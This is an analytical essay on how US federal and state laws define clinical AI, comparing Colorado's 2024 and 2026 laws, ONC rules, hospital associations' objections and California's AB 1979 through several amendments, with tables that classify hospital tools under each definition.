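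ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the civil-rights rule. Most public commenters opposed the change. Some pointed out that the cards were mainly for the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, who can study them before a tool reaches the ward. This is a good objection, because a doctor seeing a patient was never likely to read 31 disclosures. Hospitals that still want the information will have to ask for it in their contracts.

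The definition appears to remain in effect. The proposed rule kept the requirement that certified software support predictive tools, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), doesn't list this definition among those it revises. Federal law therefore still distinguishes predictive tools from written rules, but the distinction now matters much less.

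### By what depends on the output

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was billed as the country's first comprehensive AI law. It applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision." Such decisions significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a person got things like a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care.

A law that defines AI tools by the consequences of the decisions they inform can exclude spam filters without naming them. This approach works best when the decision has a clear result, such as a refused loan, and is harder to apply on a hospital ward. The Colorado law covered decisions about the provision or denial of health-care services. A man recovering from bowel surgery is already in hospital, so his sepsis score doesn't determine whether he gets care, but it may determine how soon a doctor sees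 him and whether she orders an antibiotic. "Provision" could include those choices, or it could mean only whether a patient gets a service at all.

### Seven tools under four definitions

The table applies these definitions to seven hospital tools, before any exemptions are applied. The entries are interpretations of the legal wording, not rulings by a court or regulator, and are based on the assumption that the scribe only drafts notes.

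| Tool | OECD wording | Civil-rights rule | ONC's predictive category | Colorado's 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert | Arguable | Covered | Not covered | Arguable |
| NEWS2 | Arguable | Covered | Arguable | Arguable |
| Sepsis or deterioration prediction | Covered | Covered | Covered | Arguable |
| Imaging triage | Covered | Covered | Covered | Arguable |
| Ambient scribe | Covered | Arguable | Arguable | Not covered |
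| Chart summary | Covered | Covered | Arguable | Arguable |
| UpDoc's insulin agent | Covered | Covered | Arguable | Arguable |

NEWS2 is the hardest to classify. The OECD's wording doesn't apply when a nurse adds up the points by hand, because no machine is involved, but it might apply when a computer does the same sum.

Under ONC's definition, whether a point score counts as predictive depends on where its points came from. Suppose statisticians fit a model to 100,000 patient records and find that a fast pulse adds 0.41 to a patient's risk on the model's scale, low blood pressure adds 0.79 and drowsiness adds 1.22. If they divide each number by 0.4 and round it, they get 1, 2 and 3 points, which fit on a printed card. This score seems to be predictive because its relationships came from training data, even though the card looks just like one that a committee wrote from experience. A hospital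 could argue that the card itself derives nothing and that a nurse can check every step. Experts designed NEWS2, which suggests that it falls outside the category, but a score whose points a committee adjusted to fit patient records would be somewhere in between.

Scribes and chart summaries are hard to classify for a different reason. They use language models that learned from data, but a summary may not count as a prediction, a recommendation or an analysis. It can still affect treatment, because a doctor who relied on a draft with an omission, like the one about antibiotics at Stanford, could make the wrong choice.

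The insulin agent needs the least human involvement of the seven, yet it is only arguably predictive, because people wrote its dosing rules. Both federal definitions also refer to tools that support decisions, but the agent changes the dose itself. The table counts it as covered by the civil-rights rule because HHS would probably argue that it supports the physician who set the treatment plan, though the wording of the definitions better fits software that only gives advice.

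### Covering too much or too little

A legal definition of clinical AI can cover harmless tools or miss dangerous ones, and fixing one error often makes the other worse. Suppose a hospital runs 200 programs, 20 of which could seriously harm patients. A definition based on what the programs do covers 150 of them, including all 20 dangerous ones. A definition based on the technology they use covers 40, including 14 dangerous ones. If each covered program requires 40 hours of paperwork, the first definition creates 6,000 hours of work, 5,200 of them for programs that pose little danger. The second creates only 1,600 hours but misses six dangerous programs. The better choice depends on how much harm those six would do and whether the paperwork would prevent it.

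Legislators can reduce both errors by adding to the basic definition. Colorado's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), relies heavily on exclusions. It defines "automated decision-making technology" very broadly, as any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. It then excludes spell-checkers, databases and calculators, among other things. Spreadsheets are excluded only if they don't use machine learning and a person has to analyse them.

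The wording of an exclusion can leave its scope unclear. Colorado's law excludes calculators, and its legislators presumably didn't have in mind products like UpDoc's insulin agent, which the FDA lists under drug dose calculators. The law also excludes the use of software to summarise information for a person to review, unless the software produces a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A chart summary tool could therefore lose its exclusion if an update added suggested diagnoses.

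Laws can also define AI broadly and vary the duties by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. The FDA's exemption for advice that clinicians can check similarly focuses the agency on riskier software. Risk tiers make a broad definition easier to comply with, but they also give developers a reason to argue that their product belongs in a lower tier.

Legislators can also leave the details to a regulator. Colorado's new law covers a tool only if it "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The state's attorney general may issue rules on what that means, with examples and objective indicators, after taking public comments and holding at least one hearing. A regulator can usually add an example or remove a protection faster than a legislature can amend a law. ONC removed the requirement for model cards less than two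 years after developers had to start providing them.

Finally, a law can schedule its own review. As adopted in 2024, the EU's Act required the European Commission to consider every year whether its list of high-risk uses needed changing. Colorado's new law is weaker in this respect. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and from January 2028 must report each year on enforcement, but neither provision requires anyone to reconsider the definition.

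### How Colorado replaced its law

SB 24-205 never took effect. Critics immediately objected to its broad scope, its cost to businesses and uncertainty about how to comply, according to Byte Back (2026). Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and opponents challenged it in federal court. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a judge temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The attorney general also said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

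The legislature then passed the replacement within two weeks. It was introduced on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The bill took somewhat longer to develop than those dates suggest, because it followed the recommendations of a bipartisan committee, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new bill, called the old law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

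SB 26-189 drops the old law's impact assessments. Organisations must instead tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision, explain any unfavourable result within 30 days, and offer human review of that result where "commercially reasonable". The law's definition of meaningful human review is unusually demanding. The reviewer must have training, the authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output".

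Colorado's new law exempts hospitals from most of its requirements when they treat patients. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which they can include with other paperwork on patients' rights. They must explain more if software helps decide who gets financial assistance, and the ordinary rules apply when they hire staff. The law also exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees. Holland & Knight (2026) describe these protections as absent or underdeveloped in the old law.

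The law's liability section still applies to hospitals. If a patient sues over discrimination, the law divides liability between the hospital and the developer according to each one's share of the fault. It also voids contract clauses that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, which is a limited version of what the American Medical Association wants for indemnification clauses generally.

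The Colorado Hospital Association welcomed the change. On its page *Artificial Intelligence*, it argues that the old law's "vague definitions, sweeping scope, and reporting requirements put hospitals and patients at risk". It adds that health care already has strict laws on privacy, discrimination and standards of care, and it credits careful negotiation and a broad task force for the new legislation.

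The complaint that the old law was vague was fair. The law had an exemption for hospitals that kept a human in the loop, which covered AI recommendations that needed a clinician to carry them out. But the exemption applied only if the recommendations were "not considered to be high risk", and the law's main duties already applied only to high-risk systems, so it was unclear what the exemption added.

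However, the new law does not define clinical AI more precisely than the old one. Its basic term is broader, covering computation of almost any kind, and it still does not specify whether the "provision" of health-care services includes treatment on a ward. Hospitals benefit mainly because, for most clinical tools, they no longer need to know whether the definition applies.

The association's point about existing laws is weaker. A program that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days may fall outside the FDA's device rules if clinicians can check the basis for its advice. Colorado's new law exempts the hospital that uses the program, and from 28 December federal certification will no longer require its developer to disclose how it was tested. The civil-rights rule and malpractice law still apply, but neither expressly requires anyone to check the program's accuracy before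 doctors start using it.

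## Why do hospitals oppose fixed definitions, and do their arguments hold?

The Colorado Hospital Association welcomed a law with a broader basic definition than the one it had criticised, because the new law required much less of hospitals. Hospital associations elsewhere also object mainly to the duties attached to a definition. They argue that definitions cover too much, go out of date, repeat existing rules and make the wrong party responsible. They identify real faults in particular bills, but few of their arguments justify having no definition at all.

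### What the associations asked for

The Connecticut Hospital Association came closest to rejecting any definition. In *SB 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its testimony on a general AI bill, the association urged legislators to exempt health care if the bill went ahead.

Other hospital associations wanted better definitions. *House Committee Hearing Focuses on AI in Health Care* (HAP, 2025) reports that Pennsylvania's hospital association, in its testimony on HB 1925, a bill on AI in health care, stressed the importance of clear definitions and a unified framework across sectors. Harris (2026), general counsel of the Illinois Health and Hospital Association, asked her state's senators to use common definitions across laws and industries and to update them as technology changes. In *House Bill 995* (2026), a position paper on a behavioural health bill, the Maryland Hospital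 Association agreed that AI should not autonomously diagnose or treat behavioural health patients. It opposed the bill because the text did not distinguish AI that replaces clinical decisions from AI that supports them.

The American Hospital Association (AHA), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, has argued both for and against fixed legal definitions. In its letter *AHA Response to Representative Bera on Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care*, it called definitions of AI "still highly fluid" and asked Congress to regulate the technology by how and where people use it. Yet it firmly supports one fixed definition, the 2016 exemption from device regulation for software whose advice clinicians can check. In *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input on Development of 21st Century* (2026), it endorsed the line that Congress drew between software that supports a clinician's decision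 and software that replaces it. It also asked the FDA to replace its promise not to enforce the rules against software that gives a single recommendation with a permanent allowance.

The exemption's four criteria are as rigid as those in many state bills, but they remove software from regulation instead of adding it. Hospitals that rely on exempt software want to know that it will stay exempt. They can evidently work with a fixed definition when it gives them that certainty.

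In the same letter, the AHA asked for stricter rules on consumer products. The FDA lets makers of wellness products, such as wearables, tell users that seeing a clinician may be helpful, as long as the message mentions no disease or clinical threshold. The AHA asked the agency to clarify or remove this permission, because neither patients nor clinicians can do much with a warning that doesn't explain what is wrong. This is a good argument, and it applies equally to a deterioration score that appears on a ward as a red number with no explanation.

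### Breadth

The Connecticut association argued that SB 2 "reaches practically every use of AI in healthcare". It listed five kinds of tool that the bill would make unaffordable or bury in red tape:

- software that flags abnormalities on scans;
- predictions that help to stop staff diverting drugs;
- scheduling software that predicts which patients will miss appointments;
- medication software that adjusts refills and detects dangerous interactions;
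- simulated patients for teaching students.

The worry behind this list is reasonable. If every tool requires the same paperwork, a hospital will first drop those with modest benefits, some of which may be cheap and harmless. Simulated patients are the best example, since a program that gives a student a bad practice case can't directly injure anyone.

The other four are less convincing. In the Nottingham study, mammogram readers found fewer of the cancers their AI tool had failed to mark than they found when reading without the tool, so a safety law should cover scan-reading software. A prediction about drug diversion could put an innocent nurse under suspicion. Even scheduling software can affect care, because a clinic might double-book patients it expects to miss their appointments and then have too little time for them when they come. The list supports lighter duties for some tools, but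 not an exemption for all of them.

The testimony also doesn't quote the definition, identify the duty that would make a given tool unaffordable, or estimate any costs. Breadth alone doesn't show that a definition is harmful. The federal civil-rights rule covers even paper flowcharts, yet the AHA lists it among the existing frameworks that new AI policy should fit. Hospitals can accept that definition because the duties attached to it are modest.

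Maryland's complaint, which the California Hospital Association also made about AB 1979, is more precise: a rule written for a chatbot that conducts therapy shouldn't also stop a therapist from using software to organise her notes. But the distinction between replacing and supporting a clinician is hard to write into law. Utah's draft and the American Medical Association's scheme would probably classify a pre-filled sepsis order differently, and a hospital can turn the same score from advice into an automatic call by changing a setting. A legislator who accepted Maryland's objection would have to write a longer, more exact definition that specifies who must decide what, and at which point.

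### Obsolescence

Harris argues that early laws on new technologies have sometimes had serious unintended consequences because innovation outpaced them. She applies this argument to an Illinois bill, SB 3702, which would restrict registered nurses' use of AI in direct patient care. She concedes that today's AI may not be ready for such work, but says that AI may soon make some of it feasible.

Events support her argument more strongly than she claimed. UpDoc's FDA-cleared agent already talks to patients and changes their insulin doses. A broad ban on AI in direct patient care could outlaw this cleared product while still allowing a poorly tested score that isn't used to communicate with patients.

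However, the definition in such a law may remain useful even when the ban goes out of date. A ten-year-old definition of clinical AI as software that helps to decide a patient's treatment would still cover most of today's tools. Definitions based on a particular technique go out of date more easily, as do exemptions, including the one the AHA prefers. The association told the FDA that generative AI would continue to raise questions about which applications count as medical devices.

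Hospitals' use of AI has also grown quickly, but roughly in line with their plans. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI built into their records software in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to have it within a year, which implied about 56% by 2025. The 2025 figure was 61%, only slightly more than planned. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report 77% for 2025 and describe it as far above the projection, but that figure includes generative AI tools that are not built into the records software, which the projection left out. Legislators who had asked hospitals about their plans in 2024 could have predicted the growth fairly well.

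Harris proposes treating AI law as "living policy", with scheduled reviews, clear criteria for revision and a process for updating definitions. This is a good remedy and largely answers her own objection. Its main drawback is instability. A hospital with 200 programs would have to recheck its list after every revision, and the law might reclassify a tool in the second year of a five-year contract. The AHA's request for permanence in the FDA's guidance shows that hospitals worry about instability too.

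Her other remedy is riskier. She recommended that another Illinois bill, SB 2993, which dealt with AI in prescribing, state that it did not cover existing uses, such as alerts about medicines a patient should not take. This would protect useful alerts, but being in use is poor evidence that a tool works. A similar clause in a wider law would have exempted the Epic Sepsis Model.

### Duplication and cost

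The American Hospital Association (AHA) makes its fullest case against separate AI laws in *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care*, a letter it sent in February 2026. The AHA names six areas where federal frameworks already apply to AI and warns that standalone rules could create redundancy and confusion about which rules apply when. To test this argument, the table shows what each framework would require for the FDA's example of software that suggests a single antibiotic.

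| Framework the AHA cites | What it would require for the antibiotic software |
|---|---|
| Federal privacy law (HIPAA) | Protect the patient's data |
| Federal cybersecurity frameworks | Nothing binding, because they are voluntary |
| FDA testing of medical devices | Nothing, if the software meets the exemption's other criteria |
| Transparency rules for certified records software | Disclosure of testing and performance, if the tool counts as predictive, until 28 December 2026 |
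| Civil-rights rule | Reasonable efforts to avoid discrimination |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Nothing, because they apply to insurers |

None of the six rules requires anyone to show that the software usually suggests the right antibiotic. The transparency rules come closest, but the federal government has abolished the relevant duties, effective ten months after the AHA cited them. The duplication argument depends on the other rules staying in place.

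The AHA concedes in its letter that there may be gaps in regulation and that many existing rules on devices, privacy and payment were written for "static technologies". It asks for non-binding federal guidance on matters such as monitoring and reporting for tools that are not medical devices. It also warns that extra requirements for decision support that the FDA exempts could delay useful tools, and might be impractical for a tool that a hospital needs for only six months. Even a tool used that briefly can recommend the wrong drug, though a shorter check might be enough.

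Duplication is a stronger objection when two laws cover the same subject. Harris raised it against three Illinois bills on health or consumer data, which she said would overlap or conflict with HIPAA. She proposed exempting organisations that HIPAA covers. That makes sense for a privacy bill, because HIPAA also protects privacy. The same argument would not justify exempting hospitals from accuracy rules, because HIPAA does not require accurate predictions.

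She made a similar point about SB 3601, which would require licensed professionals to disclose every use of AI in an interaction with a client. Before entering a prescription, a doctor might have to explain that the records software uses AI to check for drug interactions. Patients would hear the same sentence at nearly every visit and learn little from it. Many drug-interaction alerts only look up written rules, though, so a definition of AI that excluded simple look-ups would solve much of this problem.

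The associations say less about the burden of compliance. Pennsylvania's HB 1925 would require disclosures, attestations and annual compliance statements from hospitals, insurers and vendors, and the state's association was concerned about penalties and confidential information. In written remarks at the hearing, the chief medical officer of WellSpan Health, a Pennsylvania health system, said AI was on track to save clinicians 400,000 hours that year. If the system had 200 programs and the law required 40 hours of paperwork for each, the total would be 8,000 hours, or 2% of the time it expected to save. The 400,000 hours are the system's own estimate, and a compliance officer's hour is not the same as a doctor's, but on these assumptions AI would still save far more time than the paperwork took.

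A small hospital would find the paperwork harder. Hospitals that used AI in 2025 reported an average of about nine of the 16 uses on the survey's list. At 40 hours per use, the paperwork would take one employee about nine weeks a year, and a rural hospital may have nobody qualified to do it. The AHA says some rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff to govern and measure AI, and many of them have not deployed it. This is the best version of the cost argument, and it supports lighter duties, shared testing or public funding for these hospitals.

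The AHA also favours matching duties to risk. 24x7 reports that in December 2025 it asked the FDA to focus post-launch monitoring on riskier devices. But a regulator must decide which tools to include before it can sort them by risk.

### Who answers for the judgment?

Hospitals also worry that a definition could make them responsible for a judgment only a clinician can make. A hospital can see that a doctor clicked "approve", but not whether she thought about it. If a statute forbids the hospital to let covered AI replace professional judgment, the hospital could break the law because she approved a recommendation without thinking about it. If the statute covers every alert, that risk arises thousands of times a day.

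A badly drafted duty can also fall on the doctor. Harris was right to object to the phrase "full control and responsibility" in SB 2993. A doctor who reads an interaction alert doesn't control the drug database behind it, so a law that requires full control might lead her to stop using the alert.

But hospitals do control much of what makes good judgment possible, including staffing and the policy on who may refuse an order. A statute can require a hospital to give reviewers enough time and authority without holding it responsible for every decision they make. It can separately require the developer to test the tool and report its limits, while the clinician remains responsible for examining the patient. To divide responsibility this way, the law must also define what counts as a tool, a developer and a deployer.

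Without fixed definitions, there is a risk that nobody will be held accountable when an AI tool gives bad advice. Suppose antibiotic software keeps suggesting a drug that no longer works against a common local infection. Under the developer's licence, the clinician makes the final decision, but the clinician saw one suggestion, had no figures on its accuracy and needed to see the next patient. The AHA says that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell" and that hospitals should not bear the whole burden of keeping tools safe. The California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) describes clinicians as having full authority over care decisions. The FDA has promised not to intervene.

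Each of these positions is defensible, but together they mean nobody had to check whether the software was still right. The patient bears the harm, and the clinician whose name is on the prescription is the easiest person to blame. Courts might divide the responsibility differently, but only after someone has been hurt and has sued.

A general instruction to use AI responsibly wouldn't close this gap. An inspector couldn't ask for a list of covered tools, because the law wouldn't define which tools it covered. A careful hospital couldn't prove that it had complied, and others could avoid the rule by claiming that their software wasn't really AI. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a 2026 interview study on cancer care, one participant said that unclear guidelines lead people to "circumvent them or ignore them". Participants also said that, where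 they worked, an institution had to notify the medicines regulator before running a prospective evaluation of an AI tool, but not before buying the tool and using it on patients. If they are right, the notification rule burdens only hospitals that test their tools.

### A stricter rule for insurers

In its 2025 statement to a Senate committee, *AI's Potential to Support Patients, Workers, Children, and Families*, the American Hospital Association accepted firm rules for insurers but wanted only voluntary standards for hospitals' own tools. It wanted a suitably trained clinician to review every recommendation to deny care, whether or not AI produced it.

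Its February letter gives reasons for being strict with insurers. One study found that Medicare Advantage plans overturned more than 80% of the refusals that patients or providers appealed. This suggests that many patients face unjustified delays, although the rate may not hold for all refusals, since people probably appeal the ones they expect to win. In a survey by state insurance regulators, only 23% of plans said they told providers how and when they used AI.

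There are good reasons to regulate insurers more strictly than hospitals. An insurer saves money when it refuses care, and its reviewer never meets the patient. In a hospital, a licensed clinician is already treating the patient and can notice when a recommendation doesn't fit the patient.

The difference is harder to defend when a hospital's decision resembles a denial. Software might advise that a patient does not need an intensive care bed or is ready to go home. If a payer gives the hospital a fixed sum for each stay, the hospital also has a financial reason to agree. The patient may never learn that software was involved, and has no denial letter to appeal. If independent review by a qualified clinician is essential when an insurer refuses to pay for two more days in hospital, it is not obvious why that review should be optional when the hospital's own software recommends ending the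 stay.

A matching rule for hospitals could apply only to recommendations to withhold or end care, and not to every low score, since no ward could review all of those. It wouldn't need a definition of AI, because the AHA's own wording for insurers covers recommendations from any source. Hospitals might reply that their clinicians already make these decisions, but in that case the rule would require little change.

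The AHA has come close to asking for something like this. In the opening summary of its February letter, it recommends keeping clinicians involved whenever an algorithm might affect how patients get care or how staff provide it. Read literally, that recommendation includes hospitals' own tools, but the detailed section that follows discusses only insurers.

The AHA's position on bias shows a similar contrast. In its letter to the congressman, the AHA cited a federal rule that requires a Medicare Advantage plan to make sure a tool is not biased before using it, as an example of how regulators can address a specific use of AI. The plan, like a hospital, is a deployer and may have bought the software from someone else. When the AHA discusses hospitals' tools, it puts more emphasis on the vendor.

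Hospitals also use AI on their side of the same disputes. Richwine and colleagues found that in 2025, 30% used generative AI to write prior authorisation requests and 45% used it to generate or suggest billing codes. These uses are less dangerous to patients than a wrongful refusal, so the two don't need identical rules. Still, the AHA is consistent only on the principle that clinicians should make clinical decisions, and not on how to enforce it, because it wants the law to enforce the principle against insurers but mostly trusts hospitals to follow it themselves.

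### Do definitions slow adoption?

Strict definitions could leave patients worse off if they drove hospitals away from useful tools. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of a legal definition, or of AI law in general, on whether hospitals adopt AI.

The closest evidence comes from *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 43 American non-profit health systems in autumn 2024. It found that 77% named immature tools as one of their two biggest barriers, 47% named financial concerns and 40% named uncertainty about regulation or compliance. The last figure gives hospital associations some support, but it measures uncertainty about rules, not objections to strict ones, and a clear definition could reduce that uncertainty. The AHA likewise told HHS that unclear liability was a significant barrier, which is a reason to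 settle the rules.

Surveys abroad offer evidence on both sides. In *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Literacy, Governance Readiness, and Adoption Intentions in Romanian Healthcare*, a survey of 109 health professionals, those who thought compliance was a heavy burden were less inclined to adopt AI, while those who knew more about the law were more inclined to adopt it. One respondent in *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions* wrote, "We need clear laws and regulations before we can use AI clinically." Both surveys are small and measure opinions, so they can't show what hospitals would do under a particular law.

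American hospitals adopted AI quickly while states debated these bills. Richwine and colleagues report that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, including 69% that used predictive AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a smaller survey by a market research firm, in which the share of health systems using at least one AI application rose from 59% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. The debate alone evidently did not stop hospitals from buying AI. But few of the proposed laws covered hospital care, and Colorado's first law never took effect, so these figures are weak evidence of what a strict law would do.

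Money and existing software are strongly linked to AI adoption. After adjusting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in a larger system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones, and 16 points more likely to use generative AI. Hospitals with Epic's records software were about 20 points more likely to use each kind. Large hospitals were 14 points more likely than small ones to use predictive AI and 9 points more likely to use generative AI. The analysis did not include state law.

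A researcher could compare hospitals in a state that adopts a definition with similar hospitals elsewhere, before and after the law takes effect. This would require consistent questions in the national survey. Richwine and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of 71% for predictive AI built into records software, while their own figure for 2025 is 57%. Hospitals are unlikely to have abandoned so many models in a year. The survey's wording changed, which probably explains much of the drop. A researcher who missed that change could wrongly attribute the drop to a new law.

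### How many hospitals test their tools?

The AHA told HHS that hospitals "continually assess the strengths and limitations of all AI models they use", but its own survey shows that many don't. In 2024, 66% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients' data, according to Everson and colleagues. Only 53% had tested most or all for bias, and the same share monitored most or all after launch. Testing had become more common since 2023, when the figures were 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to Healthcare Dive.

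The AHA also points out that 74% of hospitals have several teams responsible for evaluating predictive AI. That is a useful start, but having several teams doesn't guarantee that a hospital knows how many sepsis cases its model misses.

The 2024 survey also gives results by hospital size. The testing and monitoring figures below cover hospitals that used predictive models, excluding those that did not answer. The generative AI figures cover all hospitals but count only tools built into the records software.

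| Hospital size | Used generative AI | Tested most or all models for accuracy | Tested most or all for bias | Monitored most or all after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 27% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 34% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 42% | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Small hospitals test less than others, but medium-sized hospitals test about as much as the largest. Whether a hospital belongs to a system matters more than its size. In the same survey, 76% of hospitals in a system had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For bias, the figures were 62% and 31%. Hospitals reported all of this themselves, and "tested" could mean anything from a careful silent trial to a brief look at some results.

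Everson and colleagues found that 28% of hospitals that did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models were already using generative AI, which is generally harder to evaluate. The data are from 2024, before the large increase in generative AI use. The 2025 results from Richwine and colleagues cover use but not testing, so it is unclear whether testing has kept up.

These figures weaken the case for relying on voluntary standards, because patients at independent hospitals are the least likely to benefit from them. The same hospitals would find a uniform legal duty hardest to meet. A law could put more of the work on developers, or let a small hospital rely on tests from a larger one with similar patients. The AHA prefers a voluntary certification scheme for vendors. This would help hospitals that can't run their own tests, but a vendor with a weak product could decline to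 take part.

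## What happened when California legislated a definition?

California's legislators debated these arguments in 2026 over AB 1979, a bill that Assembly Member Mia Bonta wrote and the California Nurses Association sponsored. The first substantive version, in March, was close to a ban on clinical AI. Legislators amended the bill eight times in five months, and the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September places a modest duty on hospitals. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) collects every version, the votes and the legislature's analyses.

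### From a ban to "reasonable steps"

The March version barred hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI for "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment" by a licensed clinician. Its examples included assessing patients, teaching them about their condition and handing them over to a colleague. Read literally, it banned even displaying an AI deterioration score on a patient's chart, because assessing a patient takes judgment.

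Bonta also chaired the Assembly Committee on Health, which heard the bill first. The committee's analysis, *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), suggested barring only AI that replaces professional judgment. The 9 April version did so, but it gave no test for telling software that replaces judgment from software that informs it, so a hospital could not have told whether a pre-filled sepsis order was legal.

On 23 April legislators tried a different approach. Hospitals would have to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of a "clinical decision support system", and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when approving such a decision. The bill therefore had to define the software, which it did. It also defined "clinical decision", and that definition caused more trouble.

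A June amendment changed a few words so that hospitals no longer had to ensure that a clinician exercised independent judgment, only that she kept the ability to do so. The change mattered because a hospital can leave a doctor free to disagree with a recommendation but can't make her think about it. In July legislators dropped the sole-basis rule, and in August they narrowed the definition and removed most of the penalties for hospitals.

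| Version | Main rule for hospitals | Enforcement the bill named against hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Do not use AI for any activity requiring professional judgment | Misdemeanour charges, civil penalties |
| 9 April | Do not use AI to replace professional judgment | Misdemeanour charges, civil penalties |
| 23 April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on decision support and that clinicians exercise independent judgment | Misdemeanour charges, civil penalties |
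| 17 June | As in April, but clinicians need only keep the ability to exercise judgment | Misdemeanour charges, civil penalties |
| 2 July | Take reasonable steps so that clinicians keep that ability; do not let AI perform licensed functions independently | Penalties under health facility licensing law |
| 20 August (final) | As in July, with a narrower definition of decision support | Injunctions against unlicensed practice |

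### The nurses' case

The nurses' association wanted a "human in command", meaning that the licensed professional actually makes the decision. According to the Assembly Committee on Health, the association called a human in the loop a "false promise" when AI makes the substantive decision and the clinician only supervises or signs off. Nurses had complained of AI-written handoff reports that were inaccurate or incomplete and took time to correct. The California Federation of Labor Unions added that software owes no duty to patients and that no licensing board can discipline it.

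Bonta cited the 2023 experiment in which a biased model made hospital clinicians less accurate in support of the bill. The experiment is good evidence that a human in the loop can fail, but it supports the nurses' complaint better than their remedy. The clinicians were already free to ignore the model, and many followed it anyway. Testing the model beforehand would have done more for their patients than confirming the clinicians' authority, but no version of AB 1979 required hospitals to test anything.

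### What doctors and hospitals objected to

The California Medical Association opposed the March version, arguing that it would effectively prohibit AI in patient assessment, care coordination and documentation, even under a physician's direct supervision. That was a fair reading of the text. By 1 July, legislative analysts no longer listed the association among the bill's opponents.

The California Hospital Association, which represents nearly 400 hospitals and health systems, stayed opposed for longer. In *CHA Position*, a letter the association sent to Assembly members on 19 May, Farouk (2026) set out three objections to the April version.

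Farouk objected first to the breadth of the definitions, which he wrote covered "virtually everything clinicians do with AI tools today". He gave four examples: an alert in Epic's records software, a deterioration score, a discharge summary written by an ambient scribe and a medication recommendation. He thought limiting the rule to decisions based solely on AI didn't help, because the bill defined a clinical decision so broadly. An analyst for the Senate's health committee later made a similar criticism. The definition included educating patients, which isn't obviously a decision, and didn't mention decisions about treatment.

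The association's second and best objection was to the word "ensure", which made the hospital legally responsible for something that only the individual clinician could do. Under the April version, a violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $2,500. If a court had counted each thoughtless approval as a violation, 1,000 of them could have cost a hospital $2.5 million.

Finally, Farouk saw a conflict with California's Data Exchange Framework, which requires hospitals to share patient records with one another. Hospitals use software to sort the shared records and show clinicians what they need. He argued that this software would count as decision support, and that hospitals would have to prove that clinicians weren't relying solely on it.

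This objection was the weakest, because a hospital can share records and still leave doctors free to judge them. However, a doctor treating an unconscious stranger may know nothing about his allergies except what the software displays, so she might have to base her choice of drug solely on its output. That practical problem was a good reason to drop the word "solely", but it did not show that the two laws conflicted.

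The association asked legislators to delete the whole section on hospitals' use of AI. It did not propose a better definition.

### Three tools under three definitions

The April version defined decision support as an "automated decision system" or generative AI whose output informs decisions about the provision, timing or course of care. The first term comes from an existing state law and covers processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, but not calculators or databases. The process must issue "simplified output", such as a score, that helps or replaces human decisions and materially affects people.

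The July version kept this structure but listed the kinds of output that count: a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis.

The final law keeps the list but covers only "an artificial intelligence system", and only if its output "aids clinical decisionmaking related to timing of care, diagnosis, or treatment". It uses the state's general definition of AI, under which the software must infer how to generate its output. The law excludes appointment booking, reminders, patient education, pre-visit materials and payment processing, unless the software does something that requires a licence.

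The table applies the three definitions to three of the hospital association's examples. No court or regulator has yet interpreted the law, so the entries are readings of its wording.

| Tool | 23 April | 2 July | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records alert based on written rules | Arguable | Arguable | Probably not covered |
| Learned deterioration score | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Scribe's discharge summary | Covered | Arguable | Arguable |

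The deterioration score is the simple case. Every version covers it because it is a prediction that nurses and doctors use to decide how soon to see a patient.

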